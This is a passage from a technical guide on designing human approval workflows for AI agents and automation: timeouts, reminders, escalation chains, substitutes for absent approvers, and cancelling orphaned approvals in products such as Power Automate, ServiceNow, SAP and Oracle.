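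HiveMQ's timeout can't trigger a call to the technician, but a builder could probably add the call as a separate action in the autonomous lane. The agent would then call the technician when it asks for permission to stop the line. The builder should test what happens when the operator doesn't answer, since the call has to go out even if the agent later rejects the stop.

AWS's rules for standing permissions are a sensible way to authorise holding actions. A reviewer may approve a pattern of routine operations once, and later ones then need no new request. AWS says each permission should cover a specific command, set of parameters or resource, and the company should be able to audit and withdraw it. "Pause transfers above 5,000 dollars from this account until 9 a.m." would fit these rules, but "Take any necessary security measures" would give the agent much the same freedom that the approval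 request was supposed to limit.

Even a narrow holding action can do harm. A paused transfer may be a customer's deposit on a house, and a computer cut off from the main servers may be the one that takes orders. Attackers can also trigger these actions. Chepuri and Srivastava mention attacks in which false warnings keep a robot stopped, and a fraudster could use false alarms to freeze a competitor's account every night. The company should limit how often the agent may repeat a holding action and set a time for each one to end. Without an end time, a customer whose account the agent froze on Friday could stay locked out until someone noticed the unanswered request.

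## Reminders and escalation to other people

Before an unanswered request reaches its default outcome, the company can remind the approver or ask somebody else. The supplier payment request needs to go to somebody else because its approver is on leave.

### From the first request to the final outcome

A typical arrangement works like this:

1. The workflow sends the request to the approver and starts a timer.
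2. If she hasn't answered when the timer runs out, the workflow reminds her and starts another.
3. If she still hasn't answered, the workflow sends the request to the next person or group, with a new timer.
4. The workflow repeats step 3 until it has asked everyone on the list.
5. When the last timer runs out, the workflow closes the request and applies the default outcome.

Before each reminder or escalation, the workflow should check whether an answer has arrived. An approver who gets reminders about payments she approved an hour ago will soon stop opening the reminders.

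Builders can easily forget step 5, because the chain looks complete once it reaches somebody senior. Without a final outcome, escalation only postpones the stall. UiPath's *Configure task timer* describes a timer that can pass an overdue task to another user, but the task has no timer after that. If the second person is also away, the task waits indefinitely. Oracle's *Configure Task Escalation or Expiration* gives the builder a choice of three settings: never expire (the default), expire, or escalate. A builder who chooses escalation has therefore not set an expiry and has to find another way to end the task.

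### Adding a person or replacing one

Escalation can add a second approver to the request or replace the first. Replacing the first approver makes it clear who is responsible, but the original approver can no longer answer, even if they were about to. If a second approver is added instead, both people can answer, and the company has to decide whether one answer is enough.

IBM lets the builder choose whether the first person can still finish the task after the timer runs out. According to IBM's *Modeling delays, escalations, and timeouts by using timer events*, the builder clears the "Interrupt Activity" checkbox to allow this. If the box is ticked, that person loses the task when the timer runs out.

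Escalating a request to a second person doesn't always speed it up. *Escalation*, from the document management software company Laserfiche, describes a workflow that sends a document to an employee named Sally and starts a second branch if she doesn't decide in time. The workflow continues only when every branch that has started is complete, so if the second branch asks Sally's manager and he approves at once, the workflow still waits for Sally. Users of Camunda, a process automation product, discuss the same problem in *SLA Breach in userTask*. A timer that doesn't interrupt the task leaves both the task and the escalation open, and the process ends only when both have finished. The builder has to add a step that closes one when the other gets an answer.

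Escalating a request to more people makes an answer more likely if the first response is enough, but if everyone must approve, adding an absent approver's manager can only lengthen the delay.

ServiceNow's *Ask for Approval action* lists five rules for deciding when a request is approved. "Anyone approves" suits an escalation, but "All responded and anyone approves" waits for every person to respond, including anyone on leave. ServiceNow doesn't support requesting approval twice for the same record in parallel branches, so a builder shouldn't add a manager that way. Including "Manual approvers" in the rule lets someone add the manager to the existing request by hand.

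If a reminder copies in the approver's manager but the request still names only the approver, the manager can urge the approver to respond but can't decide the request. *Approval escalation rules for stalled requests*, by the workflow software vendor Formaloo, advises against copying in senior people "for visibility" while the approver still has time to answer, and recommends reassigning the request at the deadline.

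### A schedule for the payment due on Monday

Jones suggests a schedule for purchase approvals with a reminder after two business days, escalation after four and expiry after seven. This is sensible for a purchase that can wait two weeks. For a payment request sent at 5 p.m. on Friday and due on Monday, it is useless:

| Step | In business days | In calendar days |
|---|---|---|
| Reminder | Tuesday, 5 p.m. | Sunday, 5 p.m. |
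| Escalation | Thursday, 5 p.m. | Tuesday, 5 p.m. |
| Expiry | Tuesday of the week after, 5 p.m. | Friday, 5 p.m. |

If the wait is counted in business days, even the reminder arrives a day late. Counting calendar days moves the reminder up to Sunday, but nobody else hears about the payment until the company already owes the late fee.

The builder should work backwards from the deadline. Suppose the bank's last transfer leaves at 3 p.m. on Monday and an employee needs up to two hours to check the invoice and pay by hand. The request then has to expire by 1 p.m. If two more people each need two hours to answer, the workflow has to send the request to the first at 9 a.m. and the second at 11 a.m.

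| Time | Hours after the request | Step |
|---|---|---|
| Friday, 5 p.m. | 0 | Ask the approver |
| Friday, 6 p.m. | 1 | Remind her, in case she is still at her desk |
| Monday, 9 a.m. | 64 | Ask the second person |
| Monday, 11 a.m. | 66 | Ask the third person |
| Monday, 1 p.m. | 68 | Block the payment and alert the employee who can pay by hand |
| Monday, 3 p.m. | 70 | The bank's last transfer leaves |

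In Step Functions, a Catch clause on the 64-hour timeout could start the Monday steps. The company must also authorise the second and third person beforehand, because currently only the approver on leave may approve the payment.

Nobody hears about the payment for 63 of the 68 hours before the request expires, from the Friday reminder until Monday morning. To use that time, the company would need someone on call over the weekend. It would be cheaper to have the agent send the request as soon as the invoice arrives. If the invoice had come on Wednesday, the same chain of reminders and escalations would have had two working days.

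When escalation times are counted back from the deadline, some may pass before the agent sends its request. If the agent sends one at noon on Monday, for example, the times for asking the second and third person have already passed. The workflow should then ask all three people at once instead of starting the two-hour waits from the beginning.

Some products have timers that fit this method. IBM's timer calculates an activity's due date from a work schedule, and the builder can set how long before that date escalation starts. The escalation's start time moves with the due date.

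Long chains can also contain steps that achieve little. In a 2024 ServiceNow forum thread, vikasgc1999 wanted reminders on days 2, 5 and 7, escalation to the next manager on day 7 and expiry on day 12. Because the third reminder and the escalation fall on the same day, the approver would have hardly any time to act on that reminder. It would be better to send it on day 6 and mention that the approver's manager will get the request the next day.

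### How many people to ask

If the three people have chances of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.5 of answering in time, and their answers are independent, the chance that none of them answers is 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.03, or 3 percent. The table also shows the chance that everyone answers, which matters if the rule requires every approval.

| People asked | Chance that nobody answers | Unanswered out of 200 requests | Chance that everyone answers |
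|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20% | 40 | 80% |
| First and second | 6% | 12 | 56% |
| All three | 3% | 6 | 28% |

Adding a second person reduces unanswered requests from 40 to 12 out of 200. Adding a third resolves only six more, but adds little work, because the workflow asks her about just 12 requests.

As long as each person's chance of answering stays the same, the order of the chain affects who does the work but not the final 3 percent. If the company asks the least responsive person first, 100 of the 200 requests go on to somebody else, instead of 40.

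The chance that each person answers depends on how long they have. Someone who answers 80 percent of requests within a day may answer only 40 percent within two hours. Adding people to an escalation chain with a fixed deadline gives each person less time, so a fourth or fifth person can make an answer less likely. If time is short, the company can ask several people at once and accept the first answer, though this interrupts all of them.

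#### When everyone is silent for the same reason

The 3 percent is too low if a single cause can stop all three people from answering. On a public holiday, they are all at home. If the mail server fails, none of them gets the request. A request with no invoice attached may also go unanswered by each of them in turn, because nobody can approve it without the invoice.

Suppose such a shared cause prevents all three people from answering 5 percent of requests, while each person's overall chance of answering stays the same. Their chances of answering the other 95 percent are then slightly higher, at about 0.84, 0.74 and 0.53. All three also fail to answer about 2 percent of all requests for separate reasons, which brings the total unanswered to about 7 percent, or 14 requests in 200 instead of six.

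Adding more people can't bring the chance that nobody answers below 5 percent if the holiday or the broken server affects them too. A colleague in a country with different holidays would help, as would an automated phone call when an email gets no answer. The 5 percent is an average, and on the holiday itself the chance is close to 100 percent. The final outcome of the chain therefore still has to be safe when nobody answers.

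### Reminder loops in Power Automate

Power Automate makers can build reminders into the flow that waits for the approval. Microsoft's *Approval reminders using parallel branches* (2018) gives this method:

1. The flow creates a variable named approvalDone, sets it to false and stores the list of approvers in a second variable.
2. It splits into two branches that run at the same time. One sends the approval, waits for the answer and then sets approvalDone to true.
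3. The other branch waits a day and enters a "Do until" loop, which repeats its steps until approvalDone is true.
4. Each time round, the loop emails the approvers and waits another day.

The maker can change the steps inside the loop, for example to send reminders more often after a while, skip weekends or copy in a manager. Microsoft says the loop checks approvalDone before each email, so nobody gets a reminder after answering. A maker should test this by answering a request during the first day, because a loop that checked only after sending each email would send one unnecessary reminder.

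The default limits on a "Do until" loop can end the reminders early. According to Microsoft's *Error handling*, the loop stops after 60 rounds or one hour, and it then "exits the loop without error". If the loop includes a one-day delay, the hour runs out before the second reminder, so the approver gets only one and the flow shows no error.

A user ran into this limit in the forum thread *Automating Reminders for Approval Flows*. After shortening his delay from 24 hours to one hour for a test, he received only one reminder. The respondent correctly attributed this to the one-hour default, but gave the other limit as 60 seconds instead of 60 rounds. The respondent also listed the maximums as 5,000 for the count and 30 days for the timeout. In a support article, Microsoft recommends leaving the timeout blank and raising the count.

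The maker needs to check both the timeout and the count. If the maker removes the one-hour timeout but leaves the count at 60, hourly reminders that begin at 6 p.m. on Friday stop at 5 a.m. on Monday, before anyone is at work. The whole run still ends after 30 days, whatever the settings.

The loop can also delay the action after somebody has approved it. JannB, another forum user, found that the flow didn't move on after the approver answered, because the loop was still in its delay. In the supplier's case, the third one-day delay would last from Sunday at 5 p.m. to Monday at 5 p.m. If the approver answered at 9 a.m. on Monday and the payment came after both branches, it would wait until 5 p.m. and miss the bank's last transfer. The maker should put the payment in the approval's own branch, where it doesn't have to wait for the loop.

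If the approval times out, the loop keeps sending reminders about the expired request, because the step that sets `approvalDone` to true runs only if the approval succeeds. A second copy of that step in the timeout branch would stop the reminders. Making the original step run after a timeout as well would risk accidentally making the flow fail open.

A reminder that the maker writes is less convenient than the first email because it can link to the request but can't contain working buttons. According to Microsoft, approvers can approve or reject only from emails that the approval system sends. Formaloo suggests including the due time, the requester and the details needed for the decision, which helps an approver reading on a phone decide whether to open the link immediately.

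### Reminders on a schedule

Microsoft recommends scheduled flows over long-running ones. The scheduled flow that looks for overdue requests in the two-flow design can handle reminders and escalation too. Jones gives each request a field named NextActionAt, which holds the time of its next reminder or escalation. When that time has passed, the scheduled flow:

1. confirms that the request is still active;
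2. checks whether the workflow has already processed an answer;
3. sends the reminder or escalates the request;
4. updates NextActionAt or the request's status;
5. writes an entry in the audit record.

If step 4 fails, the next run will find the old time and send the reminder again. The maker can limit duplicates by having the flow first check the audit record to see whether it has already sent that reminder.

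A scheduled flow can act only when it runs. If it runs once a day at 8 a.m., it would find nothing to do for the supplier payment on Monday and wouldn't check again until Tuesday. To meet the Monday schedule, the flow has to run at least every hour, at the right minute.

This method suits approvals that last for weeks because no run has to stay open between reminders, and one scheduled flow can serve every request in the company. A loop takes less work, so it is the simpler choice for an approval that should finish in a day or two, provided the maker has changed the loop's limits.

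### Reminders that Microsoft announced

Microsoft's *Introducing agent flows* (2 April 2025) presented Copilot Studio's new workflows, including advanced approvals. Microsoft said that these "include customizable reminders" and delegation for unavailable approvers, so makers might expect Copilot Studio to send reminders without extra work.

The April announcement described two planned features, reminders and delegation, as existing ones. Advanced approvals weren't yet in public preview in April; Microsoft's *Build advanced approvals in agent flows* (2025) announced the preview on 8 May. In July, *Advanced approvals in agent flows (preview)* listed reminders and delegation among the functions Microsoft expected to add over time.

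By the end of March 2026, Microsoft called the feature multistage approvals and had added AI stages. It had moved the planned general release to that month, according to its change history. Neither Microsoft's March 2026 instructions nor its connector reference lists a setting for reminders, delegation or escalation. Whether Microsoft has added reminders since then is unconfirmed, so a company should check its own environment for the setting before relying on it.

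The existing stages can't replace escalation. A request moves to the next stage only after a decision, and a condition between stages can test only the inputs that the flow supplied. Neither mechanism detects a missing response, so a manager assigned to the second stage doesn't receive the request while the first approver is away.

In Power Automate, someone building a flow could run a reminder loop in parallel with a multistage approval. But the flow waits for the entire approval to finish, so the loop probably couldn't detect which stage was still open. It would have to email every approver, including those who had already answered and those whose turn hadn't come.

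### Escalation settings in other products

A due date in ServiceNow can approve, reject or cancel an unanswered request, according to *Ask for Approval step*, updated in March 2026. The request doesn't go to anyone else when the date passes. In the 2024 forum thread, a reply to vikasgc1999 recommended escalating by cancelling the first request after seven days and replacing the approver.

ServiceNow's own example is fail-open. The flow approves a request if the manager doesn't answer within one business day, on a schedule of 8 a.m. to 5 p.m. on weekdays. If a company used these settings for the supplier payment, the business day would be Monday, and the flow would approve the payment at 5 p.m., two hours after the bank's last transfer. The supplier would get the money late, and nobody would have checked the invoice.

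ServiceNow also creates approval requests for inactive users by default, so that flows keep working after someone leaves. An escalation could therefore go to a manager who has left the company. An administrator can change this default with a system property.

A UiPath task timer can start when the workflow creates a task or when someone is assigned to it. According to UiPath's *Configuring task timer*, the timer can run for 15 minutes to 90 days, then either alerts the current user or reassigns the task. An alert has no effect if no one is assigned to the task. A task can have two timers, one for assignment and one for completion, so a builder can handle unassigned tasks separately.

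UiPath's agents use the word "escalation" for any request to a person, including the first. The builder can assign these requests to a group in rotation, but UiPath doesn't mention any check for absence. If one of four members is on leave, a quarter of the requests could go to her. The builder can avoid this by letting all members see and claim each request. UiPath doesn't specify whether the task timer works with requests that an agent creates, so the builder should test it.

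UiPath has separate timers for reminders and deadlines in processes drawn as diagrams. The reminder timer can fire every three days, for example, and leaves the task open, while the deadline timer ends it. A builder can use both, so that an unanswered task triggers reminders and then ends.

Conga sells a Salesforce add-on that emails approvers to warn them that requests they haven't answered will escalate. The escalation depends on time triggers that Conga can't include in the installation. Until an administrator sets them up by hand, requests won't escalate, even if approvers have been warned that they will.

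| Product | What starts the timer | When time runs out | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| ServiceNow, Ask for Approval | A due date, if the builder sets one | Approves, rejects or cancels | The flow continues; escalation needs another step |
| UiPath, task timer | Creation or assignment of the task | Alerts the user or reassigns the task | No timer after reassignment |
| Oracle, human task | The interval the builder sets; by default the task never expires | Expires or escalates | No expiry set if the builder chose escalation |
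| IBM, timer event | The start of the step, or a set time before the due date | Starts the escalation, with or without interrupting the task | Can repeat |
| Laserfiche, Escalation | The wait time the builder sets | Starts a second branch | Waits for both branches |

### Measuring response times and approval fatigue

The chances of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.5 are invented, and a company needs to estimate its own by recording when it sent each request and when the answer came. If the second person will have two hours to answer on a Monday morning, the useful figure is the share of requests sent to her on weekday mornings that she answered within two hours. The total has to include the requests she never answered, or she will look faster than she is.

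Evidence about reminders from other fields is only a rough guide. Formaloo supports sending reminders to one specific person, citing a Microsoft study of overdue pull requests, which are proposed code changes awaiting a colleague's review. Microsoft's system detected inactive requests, identified who was holding each one up and reminded that person. Formaloo acknowledges that the study concerns software reviews and can't be used to predict the result for business approvals. A programmer reviewing a colleague's code also has different reasons to respond than a manager who gets a payment request from an agent.

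A company can test the timing of reminders on its own requests by choosing at random which get a reminder after one hour and which after four, then comparing how many in each group are answered by the deadline. Comparing requests that got a reminder with those that didn't would be misleading. Only slow requests get reminders, so the reminders would seem to cause delays.

The company should also check whether approvers read the requests before answering reminders, because extra messages can make approval fatigue worse. An approver with 20 requests a day and three reminders for each would get 80 messages a day. If she approves most requests within seconds of the last reminder, response times will look excellent even though she isn't reading the invoices. An occasional test invoice with the wrong bank details, which the system can't pay, would show whether she still checks them.

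## Substitutes for approvers who are away

Escalation starts only after the first approver fails to answer. If the company already knows she is on leave, it can send the request to a substitute immediately. On the schedule for the supplier payment, the second person receives the request at 9 a.m. on Monday, but a substitute could have received it at 5 p.m. on Friday.

A substitute, whom products also call a "delegate", may answer in an approver's place for a stated period. A company can name a substitute in advance, reassign the request by hand, send it to a group from the start, or use software that checks whether the approver is out of the office.

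### Naming a substitute in advance

The approver chooses a colleague and enters the dates of her absence. In ServiceNow, she does this in her own profile and ticks what the colleague may take over (*Delegate approvals and tasks to another user*, 2026). If she ticks "Approvals" but not "All notifications", "the delegate does not receive approvals". She could easily leave "All notifications" unticked if she doesn't want to share all her email.

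The delegate may still find the request by looking for it. In the forum thread *How ServiceNow Delegates work* (2024), a user reported that the portal's approval list included the requests of a person they were covering for. The delegate also needs an approver role to approve from the portal, so an administrator should check that the delegate has one before the leave begins.

SAP's business software separates planned from unplanned absences. For a holiday, the approver names a substitute and activates the substitution, which forwards her work automatically if an administrator has enabled forwarding, according to SAP's *Defining a Substitute During a User's Absence*. In case of illness, she names a substitute in advance but leaves the substitution inactive. According to SAP's *Substitutes for Workflows*, the substitute can take over without consulting her. The substitute first has to find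 out that she is ill, however.

If an approver leaves without naming a substitute, her requests stay assigned to her until someone else acts. In Visma's business software, administrators can assign a substitute for any user (*About substitutes*). Companies should check who has this right, because an approver in hospital can't name a substitute herself.

### Reassigning the request

Reassignment moves a request that is already waiting to another approver. The absent approver doesn't need to have named a substitute, but somebody has to notice the request and have permission to move it.

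In Power Automate, the maker of a flow chooses whether approvers can reassign requests. Microsoft's *Standard approvals* lists the setting as "Enable reassignment". When it is on, an approver can pass a request to a colleague, but she has to do this herself. Administrators have no simple menu for moving someone else's request. An administrator with access to the approval tables in Dataverse can build a flow that closes the old request and creates a new one, but that is too much work to start on the day a payment is due.

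PeopleSoft, Oracle's older business software, gives administrators more help with reassigning requests. *Reassigning Approvals* describes moving requests from an approver who went on leave without naming an alternate. *Understanding Approval Reassignment* says the administrator can move all pending tasks from a person who is unexpectedly absent.

Sometimes the requester can also redirect the request. Microsoft's *Delegate a request for approval*, a training module on document approvals, describes a process that sends it to the designated substitute, or else to the direct approver or the approval administrator, in that order. This works well when the requester is an employee waiting for an answer, but if the requester is an agent, there may be nobody watching the request.

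ServiceNow users disagree about whether reassignment works there. In *Can we redirect approvals?*, a forum thread from January 2026, one respondent said that changing the approver on a pending request had failed in an earlier test because the background processes remained tied to the original person. Another said that an administrator can change the name, but preferred cancelling the request and creating a new one. According to the thread, the new approver gets no email when the name is changed. Cancelling is safer if the cancelled request can no longer trigger the action.

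### Asking a group

A group request works without anyone having to know who is on leave. The builder names several people, and the first answer decides the request. Power Automate accepts a list of addresses for this, and *Salesforce Flow Approval Processes* (Doroftei, 2026) describes approval steps that go to a user, a queue or a group.

The company has to choose the group's members beforehand and authorise each of them to approve the action. If the builder enters only one name, the request can still go unanswered when that person is away. A group can also leave a request unanswered because each member assumes another will handle it, so someone should still be responsible for checking the queue.

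In Oracle's software for preparing sales quotes, an approver's named substitute can't answer requests sent to a group, according to BigMachines' *Delegated Approvers*. If one member of a two-person group is on leave, only the other can answer.

### Checking an out-of-office status

Some approval software has its own out-of-office setting. Oracle's *Understanding Request Delegation* describes how approvers mark themselves as away and name someone to answer for them. In Sage Intacct, which is accounting software, the company chooses the delegate and the approver enters the dates. Its *Approval delegation* page says the system then reroutes new requests.

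An automatic email reply doesn't necessarily redirect approval requests to a substitute. Microsoft lists no out-of-office setting for standard approvals, so an approver who turns on her automatic reply in Outlook shouldn't expect Power Automate to reroute her requests. The flow's maker can add a step that checks a leave calendar and picks another approver if she is away. If she forgot to enter her leave, the flow will still send her the request.

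### The rules in four products

The products differ in what happens to requests that are already pending, and in who can answer them.

| Product and method | Do pending requests move? | Can the original approver still answer? | Can the substitute pass the request on? | Whose name appears? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ServiceNow, delegate | Not stated | Yes, according to forum users | Not stated | The original approver's, according to forum users |
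| SAP Business Workflow, substitute | Yes | Yes | Her own substitute doesn't see it | The absent person's, in the substitute's task list; final record not stated |
| Salesforce flow approvals, reassignment | Yes, when someone reassigns them | Not stated | Not stated | The assignee's and the reviewer's |
| Microsoft standard approvals, reassignment | Yes, one at a time, if the maker allows it | No; the old request becomes inactive | Not stated | The person who responded |

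Salesforce also has delegated approvers in its older approval processes. They can approve or reject a request but can't reassign it. The newer flow approvals don't yet support them, according to *Learning Guide*, a personal website and so a weak source. A company that moves to the newer system should test this, since its delegates might stop receiving requests without warning.

ServiceNow's approval records could mislead an auditor because an approval stays assigned to the original approver even though a delegate can answer it, according to a forum respondent in *Delegate approval* (2024). AWS recommends logging the reviewer's identity for agent approvals. When a delegate answers, the log needs to name both the delegate and the original approver. *Governance delegates*, from the access-management company Okta, describes reports that include the original approver's name and a column marking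 delegated approvals. If ServiceNow's history doesn't clearly show that a delegate answered, the builder can add a comment to the approval.

#### Do requests from agents follow these rules?

Microsoft lists Copilot Studio among the products that can use standard approvals, so its agents' workflows can use the reassignment setting. It is less certain whether the other vendors' agents can use such a setting.

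In ServiceNow, whether an agent's request reaches the approver's delegate depends on how the agent sends it. A forum user in *Stop Delegate Approver Functionality for custom application* (2025) found that a request from a flow's "Ask for Approval" step appeared for both the approver and her delegate, so an agent's proposal sent through this step should reach the delegate too. In supervised mode, the flow pauses for a user to review the agent's work in a separate panel, according to ServiceNow's *Use an AI agent action*. ServiceNow's *In-product experience for agentic workflows* describes a "Supervised by" field that identifies who must respond. Whether that person's delegate can respond instead is unconfirmed, so the "Ask for Approval" step is the better choice for an action that may have to wait over a holiday.

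ServiceNow's newer Granular Delegation feature lets approvers delegate only requests that meet certain conditions, but ServiceNow warns in *Exploring Granular Delegation* (2025) that flows and workflows don't apply the feature's rules. A company that uses flows for its agents' requests has to use the older delegation feature.

It is unconfirmed whether SAP's agents use its substitution rules. SAP Task Center, which collects tasks from several systems in one inbox, puts an absent user's tasks in a colleague's inbox only if the user set up the substitution in Task Center or in SAP Build Process Automation.

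Oracle's *Keep humans in control of AI-generated content* describes a step that pauses an agent until a person approves, but it is unconfirmed whether Oracle's vacation rules apply to that step. A builder can check by setting a vacation rule for a test user and sending that user a harmless approval request.

### When the substitute is away too

A substitute may be on leave in the same week as the approver, especially in summer or around a public holiday. When a user chooses a substitute, Visma shows whether that colleague is away, but this helps only if the colleague has already entered her leave.

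A substitute's own substitute doesn't always receive the original approver's requests. Suppose Anna names Ben as her substitute, and Ben names Carla as his. In SAP's workflow system, Carla sees Ben's requests but not Anna's. If Anna and Ben are both away, a payment request sent to Anna goes unanswered.

Software that followed the chain to Carla would avoid this problem but could run into a loop. If Anna and Ben named each other, a request could go back and forth until it expired. Visma doesn't let two users be each other's substitute during the same period. That rule wouldn't catch a loop of three, in which Anna names Ben, Ben names Carla, and Carla names Anna. To catch loops of any length, the software has to record everyone it has already tried and send the request to an administrator when a name comes up again.

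An approver may also name a substitute who isn't a valid user in the system. SAP's *Forward/Substitution functionality does not validate the E-Mail or a User Id information* reports that My Inbox, SAP's task list, accepted an invalid user name without an error. SAP's *Email or notification expected to user after substitution is created* is about customers who expected the new substitute to get a message. Approvers should tell their substitutes personally and ask them to confirm that they can see a test request.

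### Spending limits and the right to approve

Suppose the approver on leave can approve payments of up to $50,000, but her substitute's limit is $20,000. The substitute could receive a request for $48,000 and be unable to approve it. If the software doesn't check the amount, the substitute could approve the payment even though it is more than twice her limit.

Oracle's purchasing software offers two vacation rules that treat this differently. In Oracle's *How You Reassign or Delegate Specific Approval Tasks*, an order normally goes from A1 to A2 and then to A3, and B1 covers for A1:

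- If the rule delegates the task, the order goes to B1, A2 and A3.
- If the rule reassigns it, the order goes to B1, B2 and B3, the approval chain that belongs to B1.

Delegation keeps A1's superiors in the process, so people who know the purchase still see it. Reassignment may suit spending limits better if B1's superiors have to approve anything above B1's limit. But if A1 was the only approver, B1 could be the last person to review a delegated request. Oracle requires B1 to have permission to view purchase orders, which is not the same as permission to approve a particular amount. The company should test both delegation and reassignment with an amount just above B1's limit.

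SAP lets the approver restrict a substitute to certain kinds of task. This could keep payments out of the substitute's list, but it doesn't by itself distinguish a payment of 5,000 dollars from one of 48,000. Visma warns the user if the substitute lacks sufficient rights, but the warning helps only if the approver reads it before leaving and chooses somebody else.

### Substitutes who approve their own requests

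The colleague who knows the work best is often the obvious substitute, but she may also have requested the payment that needs approval. Oracle's *What happens if I delegate approvals?* describes a checkbox that controls whether delegates may approve their own transactions. In *Delegate approvers* (2025), a ServiceNow forum user asked for the same protection and learned that the standard product doesn't have it. The respondent suggested Granular Delegation, but its rules don't apply to approval requests from flows.

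Agents make self-approval harder to detect. If an employee gives an invoice to an agent and the agent requests approval under its own account, the agent is recorded as the requester. A check that compares only the requester's and approver's names would then let the employee approve her own invoice.

The builder should therefore save the name of the employee who started the agent or supplied the invoice, and compare it with the name of the person who answers. Power Automate returns the responder's name and email address, so a flow can compare the two before it pays. If an incoming email started the agent, there may be no employee to compare, but the company still has to keep the person who entered the supplier's bank details from approving the payment.

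### Delegations that don't end

An approver who comes back from leave may forget to cancel the delegation. *Approval delegates*, from the staff-planning software company ChartHop, describes an "always on" checkbox, ticked by default, that lets the delegate keep approving requests until someone removes her. This suits an assistant who handles approvals all year, but an approver who wants cover for two weeks has to untick the box and enter the dates.

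A required end date can be set so far ahead that it has no practical effect. SAP's sample data for developers, for example, includes a substitution that ends on 31 December 9999. A company could limit substitutions to, say, 60 days and send administrators a monthly list of active ones.

Some requests may stay with the substitute after a delegation ends. In Sage Intacct, requests that moved to the substitute stay with her after the approver returns. SAP Business ByDesign, a product for smaller companies, sends back tasks that the substitute hasn't started but leaves the others with her. If the substitute opened the payment request, set it aside and then went on leave, the request would wait for her even though the original approver was back.

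### The same person in two stages

Microsoft warns against naming the same person in two stages of a multistage approval. A maker who follows this advice can still end up with a duplicate when an approver goes on leave and the substitute is already assigned to another stage.

The finance reviewer in the second stage may also be the substitute for the manager in the first. If the manager is away and the flow replaces absent approvers before it starts the approval, it puts the reviewer in both stages and should fail.

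The result is less clear if the manager reassigns her request to the second-stage approver after the approval has started. Microsoft's warning covers the stage's settings but not reassignment. It is unconfirmed whether multistage requests allow reassignment at all. If they do, the platform might block this one, fail when the second stage begins, or let the same person answer twice. A maker should test this with two users and an approval that has no consequences.

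Other products have rules that keep the request moving. In PeopleSoft, if an administrator reassigns a request to someone who has already approved it, the system approves it automatically. ChartHop's *Acting as a delegate* explains that one approval can count for every role a person has in the same stage, whether as an approver or as a delegate. These rules save time, but a company that wanted two people to check a contract gets only one. For a large payment, a failed flow might be better, as long as someone gets an alert.

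The simplest solution in Copilot Studio is to assign two people to each stage, with no one in both stages, and let the first response count. The manager and her deputy could share the first stage, and two accountants the second. The flow then doesn't have to replace anyone when one of them is on leave. If the company can't spare four people, the flow should check whether the same person is assigned to both stages before it starts the approval and, if so, ask an administrator to choose someone else.

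### Who could have approved the supplier payment

Suppose that before Friday the company had authorised somebody else to approve the payment. The table shows what else would have had to happen for an answer to arrive before the bank's last transfer at 3 p.m. on Monday.

| Mechanism | Needed before the request at 5 p.m. on Friday | Answer by Monday? |
|---|---|---|
| Named substitute | Her name, the right dates and working notifications | Yes, if she is at work on Monday |
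| SAP substitute for an unplanned absence | Her name | Only if she learns of the absence and takes over |
| Manual reassignment | Permission to move the request | Only if somebody notices it in time |
| Group request | At least two authorised members | Yes, if one of them answers on Monday |
| Out-of-office routing | A delegate and an out-of-office status | Yes, if the delegate is at work |

An approver who stops work on Friday may enter Monday as the first day of her leave, so a payment request that arrives on Friday evening comes before the substitution begins. In SAP's workflow system, the substitute would still see the request on Monday, because active substitution includes existing requests. Sage Intacct reroutes only new requests, so this one would stay with the approver. She should start the substitution when she stops work on Friday, or answer everything in her queue before she goes.

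For payments that may fall due the next working day, a group request is the best of these options because it doesn't depend on the approver entering her leave correctly or on anyone noticing she is away. The company needs to plan the group's holidays so at least one member is always at work. A builder can test this by telling one member to ignore a request and seeing whether another answers it.

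## Late answers, expired approvals and repeated requests

An approver who comes back from leave may find a request to pay a supplier in her inbox with a working "Approve" button, even though the request expired a week ago. If she clicks it, her late answer shouldn't release the payment, and the software should notify her that it didn't. In Power Automate, the payment stays blocked, but she may never find out that her approval had no effect.

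### Orphaned approvals in Power Automate

Makers call a request that stays open after its flow fails an orphaned approval. According to Microsoft, the requester or an administrator has to delete it manually. One user in the Microsoft forum thread *How to delete an Approval if its Timed out?* describes a flow that had moved on to a second approval while people kept answering the first, unaware that their responses had no effect. In *Cancel Approval flow after user cancels request*, the user syhrh raised the same problem with leave requests that employees had already withdrawn. According to the replies, cancelling the flow run leaves the approval open.

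An orphaned approval can do harm even though no payment is made. For example, an approver who believes she has authorised a supplier payment may tell the supplier that the money is on its way. Nobody then makes the payment manually, and the company discovers that it is missing when the supplier calls again.

Sending the request again adds to the confusion. In the thread *Approvals and Timeout*, a maker used three rounds of requests, letting each time out after two weeks before sending the next. The expired email still accepted a decision and comments, so the maker worried that people who had answered it would skip the live one. A reply explained that the email updates when somebody responds but not when the request times out. Three two-week waits add up to 42 days, so a single run would reach its time limit during the third.

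### Closing the old request

The flow can close a timed-out request in Dataverse. It needs the approval's ID to do this, so the forum answer uses separate "Create an approval" and "Wait for an approval" actions and takes the ID from the first. The two actions have to be close together so that the flow doesn't miss an early answer.

Deleting the Dataverse record removes the request from the approver's list but not the email from her inbox. One user reported that opening a deleted request in Teams produced the message "Something has gone wrong. Wait a bit and try again." Trying again will not work, because the request no longer exists. Deletion also destroys evidence that the company asked for her approval.

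Cancelling an approval by updating its record keeps the evidence. HubSite 365's *Power Automate* (2026), a summary of a demonstration on a Microsoft community call, gives four values to set: Stage to "Complete", Status Reason to "Canceled", Result to "Canceled" and Status to "Inactive". The update requires access to Dataverse and typically a premium licence. Microsoft also lists "Expired" as a status reason, which would describe the event better, but HubSite 365 warns that this value may not work reliably.

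Sources disagree about whether a waiting flow responds to the update. HubSite 365 says it does. SharePains' *Cancel approvals pattern* (2019) warned that changing the records directly might not be fully supported, and one of its readers found that "Wait for an approval" kept waiting after the cancellation. A reader of Matthew Devaney's *Cancel An Approval In Power Automate* reported the same after Microsoft changed the product. This matters little for a request that has timed out, because its flow has already stopped waiting, but a maker who wants to withdraw a request early should test this first.

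There are other ways to cancel, each with a drawback:

- The sender can cancel a pending request from the "Sent" tab in Teams, according to Microsoft, but only by hand.
- Devaney's flow calls a web address that Teams uses. He found it by watching his browser's traffic, and Microsoft doesn't document it. One reader could still answer the cancelled request in Power Automate.
- Microsoft has a beta programming interface with a cancel command, which only the approval's owner can use.

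Salesforce's *Cancel Approval Submission Action* describes a supported command that lets an approval administrator cancel a pending request and record the reason.

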